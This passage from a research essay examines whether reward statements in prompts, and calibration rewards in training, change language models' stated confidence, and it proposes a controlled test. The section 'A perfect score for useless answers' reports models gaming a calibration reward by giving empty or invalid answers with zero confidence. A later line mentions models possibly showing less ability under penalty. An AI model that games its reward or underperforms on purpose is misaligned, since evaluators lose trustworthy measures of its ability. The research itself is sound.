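| Average predicted chance of recall | 38.2% | 49.7% | 43.8% | 52.9% |
| Average overconfidence, in percentage points | 0.5 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Discrimination (gamma) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Without payment for their predictions, people were right on average about how much they would remember. Payment made them overconfident, because it raised their predictions but not their recall. In the first experiment, payment improved how well predictions separated remembered words from forgotten ones, as measured by gamma, which is 0 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation (p = .011). The second experiment did not confirm the improvement (p = .36). Payment did not reduce a known illusion in which people expect to remember words in large type better than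 they do.

The researchers' explanation is that the prospect of winning money puts people in a good mood, which makes them more optimistic about everything, including their memory. They did not measure mood, but rely on earlier studies. In one, a better mood accounted for the extra overconfidence. In others, possible gains raised confidence and possible losses lowered it.

The payment rule could also have distorted the predictions, but it does not readily explain the overconfidence. Like the even-odds bets in play money, it favours extreme predictions, with 100% for words that a person will probably recall and 0% for words that they will probably forget. Because people recalled fewer than half of the words, this incentive would probably have lowered more predictions than it raised.

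Bröder and colleagues also had to prevent participants from collecting the full reward for accuracy by memorising only six words, then predicting 100% for those and 0% for the other 54. They therefore paid participants more for each additional word they recalled, so that after the first word, recalling another always earned more than a wrong prediction about it could cost.

Even real money did not reliably improve people's self-assessment in these experiments, which makes the weak effect of stated rewards on models less surprising. But the experiments can't explain why the models respond as they do. A person offered money can concentrate harder, admit a doubt they would otherwise have kept quiet, or become more optimistic at the thought of winning. It is unclear whether a promise in a prompt affects a model in any comparable way.

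### How training applies a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Each reply contains an answer and a stated confidence q, and earns

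c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.9 in some replies and 0.6 in others. The average reward is 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27 for replies with 0.9 and 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 for those with 0.6. Over many such questions, training makes 0.6 the more likely figure. This can happen without the model having any information about the score. The RLCR prompt has instructions to give an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it and a confidence figure, but it never mentions a reward.

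Li and colleagues apply the Brier score more directly in ConfTuner. They use the probability that a model assigns to each possible confidence figure to calculate the expected penalty, then adjust the model's weights to lower it. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has an 80% chance of writing "90%" and a 20% chance of writing "40%". The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.68, and shifting probability from "90%" to "40%" reduces it. Right answers shift probability toward higher figures, so over many similar questions the model's stated confidence settles near its actual success rate.

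The training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. Across five question sets, the Llama model's average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67.

### Training compared with prompting

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model should sometimes be unsure. They trained a second copy with the usual right-or-wrong reward and tested both copies with and without a request to analyse the uncertainty in the answer.

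| Training reward | Request to analyse uncertainty | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, asking for reflection alone lowered calibration error by 0.03, while changing the training reward alone lowered it by 0.28. Discrimination also improved. AUROC was 0.50 with the usual reward, no better than guessing, on both HotpotQA and the other datasets, and RLCR raised it to 0.69 and 0.68. Training therefore worked much better than asking for reflection, but the model was not promised anything, so these results do not test the effect of promising a reward.

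The token probabilities of the model trained with the usual reward already gave some information about its errors. Their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly higher than that of RLCR's written confidence. The model's own written confidence was almost always between 0.9 and 1, so it did not convey this information.

A Brier reward does not always improve discrimination this much. On Qwen3-8B, RLCR raised AUROC on HotpotQA only from 0.53 with the usual reward to 0.58, although it did better on the other question sets (0.71 against 0.62). Wang, Luo and colleagues, also using Qwen3-8B, found that a Brier penalty improved calibration but not AUROC.

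### Whether the usual reward harms calibration

A right-or-wrong reward, like accuracy-only grading, gives a model no credit for expressing doubt. Isha Puri, one of the lead authors, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration.

The evidence for this is mixed. On the six question sets outside the training data, calibration error rose from 0.40 in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 0.46 after training with the usual reward. But on HotpotQA the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, closer to the model's high confidence. The increase on the other six sets may depend on how the researchers asked for confidence. They asked the original model for it in the prompt, but got it from the trained model by adding a sentence after its answer. When they asked the trained model to analyse its uncertainty,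 its error on the six sets was 0.39, about the same as before training.

In two other models, the usual reward barely changed calibration outside the training data. Calibration error stayed at 0.48 in OLMo 2 and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 in Qwen3-8B. The safer conclusion is that this reward does nothing to correct high confidence, so a model looks well calibrated only where it is accurate. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the trained Qwen2.5-7B was well calibrated without adjusting its confidence to the questions, because it stated 85% to 100% confidence and got about 90% of them right.

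### A perfect score for useless answers

The trick that Bröder and colleagues worried about also appears in training. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for accurate confidence, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Every answer was wrong, as the model predicted, so its calibration error and Brier score were both 0, the best possible score.

RLCR's extra point for a right answer removes the advantage of failing on purpose. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is

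p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so a better answer always earns more. A logarithmic penalty lacks this guarantee, because it grows without limit as a wrong answer's confidence approaches 100%. With natural logarithms, the average reward becomes

p + p·ln(p) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p),

which is below 0 until p reaches about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose than by giving an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right.

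Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a guessing game with five options, where the model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer and never guessed correctly, while the one trained with the Brier penalty guessed correctly 34.4% of the time. The problem did not appear on HotpotQA, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty got 59.5% right.

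### Training only the confidence

A logarithmic reward is safe if it can't influence the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question and then treated the answer as fixed. The model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and training rewarded only that figure. The reward was log(q) if the answer was right and log(1 − q) if it was wrong, where q is the stated confidence converted to a probability, with a cap on the penalty.

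The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They used the same prompt before and after training, so a change of wording can't explain the results.

| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

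Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%, so the whole improvement there was in the stated confidence. The much higher AUROC also shows that the model had not merely learned to state lower confidence. AUROC rose less on MedQA and CommonsenseQA. Calibration error fell about as much on MedQA as on TriviaQA, but it did not improve on CommonsenseQA. The tests covered only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

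Much of the necessary information was probably in the model before training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small program to predict from the original model's activations whether its answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.82. The model's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.59, which rose only to 0.64 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 0.67 when it asked for five guesses with a probability for each. A prompt could therefore in principle improve discrimination a great deal without giving the model new knowledge, but these prompts achieved only a small part of that improvement.

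The researchers also noticed that assigning the model a role, such as "expert", changed its stated confidence, so they left roles out of the prompt. Some experiments with stated rewards do assign one. In Todasco's pilot, for example, only the betting prompt called the model an expert gambler.

### Training on a threshold in the prompt

In the experiments with stated thresholds, nobody applied the announced penalties to the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, by training Qwen3-4B on the penalty that each prompt described. They gave the model mathematics problems with the threshold rule from Kalai and colleagues' preprint and chose the threshold t at random for each problem.

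The model still did not learn to use the threshold in the prompt. Its rates of refusal and error hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused some problems even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers think that constantly changing the threshold made the training signal too noisy. The result suggests that applying a stated penalty during training is not enough to make a model act on it. But this was a preliminary experiment with a small model and only 60 training steps in the published results, so longer training or a larger model might work.

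They therefore took the threshold t out of the prompt. The model states a confidence p, and a program withholds the answer if p is below t. The researchers rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. They then averaged the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 so that they could reward p without choosing one threshold.

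If the answer is right, the thresholds below p contribute p in total, and the thresholds above p, where the program abstains, contribute p − p². The sum is 2p − p². If the answer is wrong, the thresholds below p contribute −p instead, so the sum is −p + (p − p²) = −p². These sums equal RLCR's rewards, 1 − (1 − p)² and −p². Training on the Brier score is therefore equivalent to training a model for every threshold at once, with a program comparing p to the threshold.

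This version worked much better. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, training raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90. Training with only the usual right-or-wrong reward raised it to 0.79 and also slightly improved calibration.

Some of the improvement carried over to the factual questions in SimpleQA, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The rise in AUROC supports this better than their calibration results do. The calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, but the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so its average confidence must still have been roughly 40% to 50%.

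### Self-knowledge or knowledge of hard questions

As in the Delegate Game, good performance after such training may only reflect which questions are hard for language models in general. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give confidence figures for GPT-4o's answers, and compared these with GPT-4o's own figures.

The smaller Llama model had a calibration error of 0.10, versus 0.16 for GPT-4o, and an AUROC of 0.63, versus 0.59. Most of the AUROC advantage came from one of the five question sets, and the two models were nearly equal on the other four. Even so, a smaller model should not have been able to match GPT-4o if GPT-4o's stated confidence had drawn on much private knowledge of its own errors. The Llama model had learned in training to assess answers it had not written, so a high AUROC after such training is not by itself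 evidence that a model knows its own abilities.

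## What a stated reward can measure and what it cannot

A stated reward reaches the model only as extra words in the prompt, and other words can also change its self-assessment. Before attributing a change to the reward, researchers have to know what else in the prompt changed and how much the same model's confidence varies without a reward.

The table compares the main experiments. The fourth column lists differences between conditions other than the reward itself.

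| Experiment | What the prompt rewarded | What the model gave | What else changed | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | Right answers, with tips of up to a trillion dollars | Answers | Nothing in the two tip prompts | Average accuracy, hardly at all |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Hedging when unsure, or confident brevity | Answers, with or without hedging | The prompt also set a style | Hedging and confident errors more than accuracy |
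| Wang and colleagues | Right answers, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong ones | Answer or abstention, and confidence | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | Right answers, with various penalties | Answer or refusal | Nothing | Refusals, mainly in Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Kalai and colleagues | Right answers and abstaining | Answer or abstention | An instruction stated the threshold | Abstention, but too little |
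| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* | Right answers and abstaining | Answer or abstention | Reply format, varied separately | Abstention, with the format but hardly with the threshold |
| *I-CALM* | Right answers and abstaining | Answer or abstention, and confidence | Request for a confidence figure and principles such as telling the truth, varied separately | Coverage, with every component |
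| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Nothing; the prompt only set a threshold | Answer or request for help | Nothing | Abstention |
| Todasco | Winning bets on other models' answers | Prediction and stake | Goal, role, reply format and feedback | Improvement over the rounds |
| *MIRROR* | Winning bets on the model's own answers | Answer and bet | Reply format | Accuracy, but on unequal sets of questions |
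| Fang and colleagues | Honest confidence | Answer and confidence | Feedback on overconfidence | Average confidence; AUROC inconsistently |
| Barkan and colleagues | $1 for success, −$1 for failure | Estimate and decision | Growing feedback | Acceptance of contracts, more than estimates |

Only Fang and colleagues gave points for accurate confidence, and their game also told the model when it was overconfident. ConfidenceBench comes closer to isolating such a reward because its two prompts differ by one sentence. But that sentence both promises ten points and draws attention to judging correctly, and either could have an effect.

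*I-CALM* tested the effect of removing each part of its prompt. The full prompt asked GPT-5 mini for a confidence figure, stated payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth. With the full prompt, the model answered 56% of the questions from PopQA. It answered 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles, and 25% without the request for a confidence figure. The request therefore raised the share of questions answered by 31 percentage points, while the payoffs lowered it by 20.

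The payoffs also seemed to reduce calibration error, which was 0.17 without them and 0.10 with them. In RiskEval, the test by Wang and colleagues, confidence stayed flat whatever the penalty. The results may differ because of how the researchers collected the confidence ratings. In I-CALM, a model that abstained still had to guess and rate its confidence in the guess, and GPT-5 mini often rated these guesses at around 0.3. More abstention therefore produced more low ratings, which improves an overconfident model's calibration even if the payoffs have no direct effect on its confidence.

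### How far confidence moves without a reward

The September 2026 study *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* measured how the wording of a request affects models' confidence ratings when their answers are fixed. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 99 trivia questions and rated the probability that each answer was right. They then rated the same answers again under two equivalent wordings. One was a paraphrase, and for the other, the models gave the probability that the answer was wrong, which was subtracted from 1.

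The confidence figures moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed 0.8, so a program that forwards only answers rated above 0.8 would have treated them differently. AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek Flash with the paraphrase. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one rewording and to 0.909 with the other.

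These averages ignore the direction of each change. If half the confidence figures rise by 0.05 and half fall by 0.05, the mean absolute change is 0.05 but average confidence stays the same. A study of rewards should therefore report the average change with its sign, because otherwise almost any sentence added to the prompt will seem to have an effect.

The study is careful but small. Claude Sonnet 5 got only eight answers wrong, so each of them determines an eighth of its AUROC. If one wrong answer had moved from below to above 40% of the right ones in the ranking, AUROC would have fallen by 0.05, as much as the larger drop. The researchers also did not repeat the original request word for word. DeepSeek Flash ran at temperature 0, which removes most random variation, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not, so some of its changes may be noise.

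The timing of the request for confidence mattered more than its wording. When DeepSeek Flash stated its confidence together with its answer, its calibration error was 0.029, so its average confidence must have been within 3 points of its 91% accuracy. When it rated the same answers afterwards, its average confidence was 78%, at least 10 points lower, with no reward involved.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions. It measured how much a model's stated confidence on each question varied when the prompt was reworded but the answer kept its meaning. The standard deviation averaged 0.014 across ten wordings of the request for an answer and 0.087 across seven wordings of the request for confidence. Part of the latter variation comes from converting phrases to numbers. Some of those seven wordings asked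 for a phrase, and "Almost certain" was counted as 0.95, so a model that would otherwise have written 100% seemed to lose 5 percentage points.

Low averages can also hide extreme cases. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters answered a question about the element with the symbol Ti under ten versions of the prompt. It gave the same answer every time, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% the other five.

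*Look It Up* (2025) is more reassuring. On 100 questions, the figures that GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model gave under two equivalent requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But the correlation would be 1 even if the second wording lowered every figure by 0.2, so it cannot rule out a uniform shift. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the effect of wording depends on the questions and is most noticeable on TruthfulQA, though it tested only two wordings.

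Rewording a prompt may change part of the computation behind a model's stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the internal components most responsible for inflated confidence in a small Qwen model. Depending on the rewording, six to eight of the top ten components remained in the top ten. The paper reasonably presents this as a sign of stability, but two to four components dropped out.

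Informal tests have produced much larger swings, but these deserve little weight. In one test, an independent researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its chance of correctly multiplying two nine-digit numbers. The estimate was 0.1% when the model only had to give a number, and 15% to 25% when it then had to prove it. The researcher ran each prompt four times in a chat window and discarded the outlier, which makes the results look more consistent than they were. Another prompt in the same test also asked for an estimate followed by a solution, but the estimates for multiplications of this size stayed below 0.5%, so being asked to do the task can't be the whole explanation for the higher estimates.

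Whether a model answers can change even more than its confidence. With no points on offer in *I-CALM*, Llama 3 8B answered 96% of the questions under a plain prompt, but only 0.2% when the prompt asked it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from about 97% to 29%.

### Rival explanations of a shift

Suppose a prompt promises points for accurate confidence, and a model that is right 70% of the time lowers its average confidence from 90% to 80%. Its calibration may well have improved, but the promise could have caused the change in several ways.

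The promised reward may have helped the model use more of its internal information about its errors when stating its confidence. There is often room for improvement, since Bani-Harouni and colleagues predicted a model's errors much better from its activations than from its written confidence. If the reward helped in this way, confidence should drop mainly for wrong answers, and AUROC should rise.

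Alternatively, the promise may have changed only the threshold for answering, in which case a confidence figure collected separately should stay the same. But if the model withholds its doubtful answers, the average confidence of the rest goes up, so a researcher who looks only at those will still see a change.

The wording may also make a model more cautious, regardless of the points offered. Words like "penalty" and "wrong" tend to appear in texts where people are careful, so a model may write lower figures after reading them. The principles in *I-CALM* had no points attached, but they also made GPT-5 mini answer less often. In Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the principles improved the choice of when to abstain more than adding a reward for abstaining did.

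Finally, the model may respond to what the researcher seems to want. Psychologists have the same problem with people who guess the purpose of an experiment and behave accordingly. A prompt that offers points for abstaining suggests that the researcher wants the model to abstain sometimes, however many points it offers. A prompt can also penalize admitting an ability, which may lead the model to report or show less of it.

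GPT-5 mini seems to treat extreme rewards and penalties more as hints than as numbers to calculate with. When a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, answering is the better choice only if the model is more than 70% likely to be right. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves that threshold to 99.4%, yet the model withheld 47% of the answers it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. When the researchers instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, answering became pointless, because even a right answer earned only 1. The model then withheld 78% of the answers it would have got wrong, but still gave 68% of those it would have got right.

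Some of I-CALM's other results do point to better access. The paper compares the full prompt with a cut-off on stated confidence, set so that each model answered the same number of questions either way. The score was the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The full prompt scored slightly lower than the cut-off for GPT-5 mini (0.44 against 0.48), slightly higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33), and much higher for Llama 3 8B (0.49 against 0.28).

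The scoring method could account for nearly half of Llama's gain. The model had to guess after each abstention, and the published figures imply that it got 27% of all questions right with the full prompt and 30% in the comparison. If its guesses after abstaining were less accurate than they could have been, the scoring counted some questions it could have answered correctly as errors avoided. The rest of the gain may not be due to the points either, because the principles helped Llama more than the reward for abstaining did.

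### Whether a model has reason to believe the promise

A person in a paid experiment can expect to be paid, but a language model has no bank account, usually keeps no memory of the conversation, and in many of these experiments is never shown its score. The offer of a trillion dollars is false. A researcher can honor an offer of points by recording the score, but the score has no consequences.

A model might still have some reason to act on the offer. In reinforcement learning, programs score a model's replies, and a prompt that states a scoring rule resembles that setup. The model can't tell from the prompt alone whether the score will count. But this is speculation about what a model might infer, and the experiments in the table did not measure what models believed.

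A stated reward may affect a model's answers without being believed. People try to win at Monopoly although the money is worthless, because the rules define what winning is. A stated reward could likewise work by describing the goal, in which case it should have no more effect than an instruction to report accurate confidence.

Many prompts both state a reward and tell the model to maximize it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models with a prompt that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, and then told the model to maximize the expected reward. The comparison prompt also allowed "I don't know", which kept the reply format constant, but it left out both the points and the instruction to maximize them. Either omission could therefore explain a difference in results.

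To test whether a shift in confidence depends on the model believing the promise, researchers could describe the same points and add that nobody will award them. If confidence shifts just as much, the shift does not depend on belief. Asking the model whether it believes the promise would not be enough, because its answer would be another self-report that depends on wording. In a similar comparison by Belotti and colleagues, models that expected no payment were about as accurate as those promised money.

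In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models' texts hardly improved when an outcome the model preferred was at stake. The preferences may not motivate effort, but disbelief could also explain the result, because the models may not have believed that a sponsor would fund the outcomes.

### A controlled test

A clean test would collect each model's answers once, with a plain prompt, and keep them fixed. In a new conversation, with or without a promised reward, the model would see a question with its own answer and state the probability that the answer is right. Accuracy can't change, so any change in calibration error or AUROC must come from the stated probabilities. But this test can't measure whether a reward improves the answers themselves, or the judgement a model forms while answering.

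Each request would contain one of seven messages of similar length:

1. A neutral sentence about the task.
2. A sentence stressing that accurate confidence is important, with no reward.
3. A promise of up to 1 point, depending on the Brier score.
4. The same promise with up to 10 points.
5. The same promise with up to 1,000 points.
6. The 10-point rule, with a statement that nobody will award the points.
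7. A promise of up to 10 points for stating high confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

Multiplying all the points by 1,000 does not change which confidence figure is best. If the 1,000-point promise lowers confidence more than the 1-point promise, the model is probably treating the larger number as emphasis. Finding no difference is harder to interpret. Multiplying all the payoffs in *I-CALM* by the same factor changed almost nothing, which is the expected result both for a model that calculates correctly and for one that ignores the numbers.

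The reversed reward helps to separate the rival explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for accurate confidence | Reward for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better access to self-knowledge | Right and wrong answers move apart, and AUROC rises | AUROC has no reason to rise |
| New threshold for answering | Only abstention changes | Only abstention changes |
| Caution suggested by talk of scores | Average confidence falls | Average confidence falls |
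| Doing what the prompt seems to want | Average confidence follows the hint | Average confidence rises |

A model that pursued the points for their own sake would also raise its figures under the reversed reward. But it should respond less when the prompt says that nobody will award the points, while a model that follows hints may respond just as much.

Every message should appear with two reply formats, one that asks only for a probability and one that also lets the model abstain. If the "I abstain" line in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* had appeared only in prompts with a scoring rule, its large effect would have looked like an effect of the rule.

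The test also needs paraphrases of each message, because incidental wording can change a model's answers. In the same study, Dongsun Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of the questions, but adding a sentence that asked for a reply of a few words raised that to at least 93%. Six paraphrases would be a reasonable minimum. If the reward does nothing, each paraphrase is as likely to raise average confidence as to lower it, and all six will shift it in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 in 64). Repeating the neutral request word for word would show how much of the variation is random.

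Researchers should report calibration error and AUROC as well as the mean shift, because very different changes can have the same mean. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and states a confidence of 0.90 for all of them. Lowering every figure to 0.80 shifts the mean by −0.10, and lowering only the figures for wrong answers to 0.57 shifts it by almost exactly the same amount. The first change results in lower calibration error, while the second results in higher AUROC.

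Even a higher AUROC does not necessarily reflect a model's knowledge of its own abilities. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor that used only the difficulty of each question, not the answer, and it had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration. Real models may be similar. When the models in the study gave several answers to one question, their stated confidence differed on average by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. A test of self-knowledge should therefore include different answers to the same question and compare the model's confidence with how often other models get the question right. In a comparison of this kind, OLMo 3 after Moon's training chose which questions to answer no better than a rule based on other models' accuracy.

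### How many questions the test needs

Wording alone moves individual figures by around 0.05, so the test has to detect small average shifts. Let δ be the smallest shift worth detecting and σ the standard deviation of the change in confidence from one message to another on the same answer. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the number of questions is approximately

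n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)².

With δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.15, this gives (2.80 × 7.5)² = 21² = 441, or about 440 questions for each paraphrase. Every message can use the same 440 questions, because each comparison is between two ratings of the same answer. Seven messages, two formats and six paraphrases make 84 combinations, which at 440 questions each comes to about 37,000 short requests per model. Detecting a shift of 0.01 would take four times as many questions.

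The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption. The changes in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* averaged 0.043 to 0.084 in size, which would imply a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.11 if they followed a bell curve around zero. But some answers in that study moved by 0.2 or more, so a larger figure is more cautious. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a study with 99 questions could reliably detect only average shifts of 0.04 or more.

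AUROC needs a larger sample. If it is about 0.7, the model gets half of the 440 questions right, and the AUROCs under two messages have a correlation of 0.5, then by a standard approximation the test could reliably detect a change of about 0.07. Detecting a change of 0.03 would take roughly 2,400 questions. Easy questions increase the number needed, because a model that gets 92% of 440 questions right makes only 35 errors to compare with its correct answers. Researchers should therefore choose questions that the model gets wrong about half the time.

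Researchers should also decide in advance which shifts are too small to matter. Moon did this for abstention, deciding before grading that a rise would count as no practical response if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was below 3 percentage points. Without such a limit, a small study that finds no significant shift could be mistaken for evidence that the reward has no effect.
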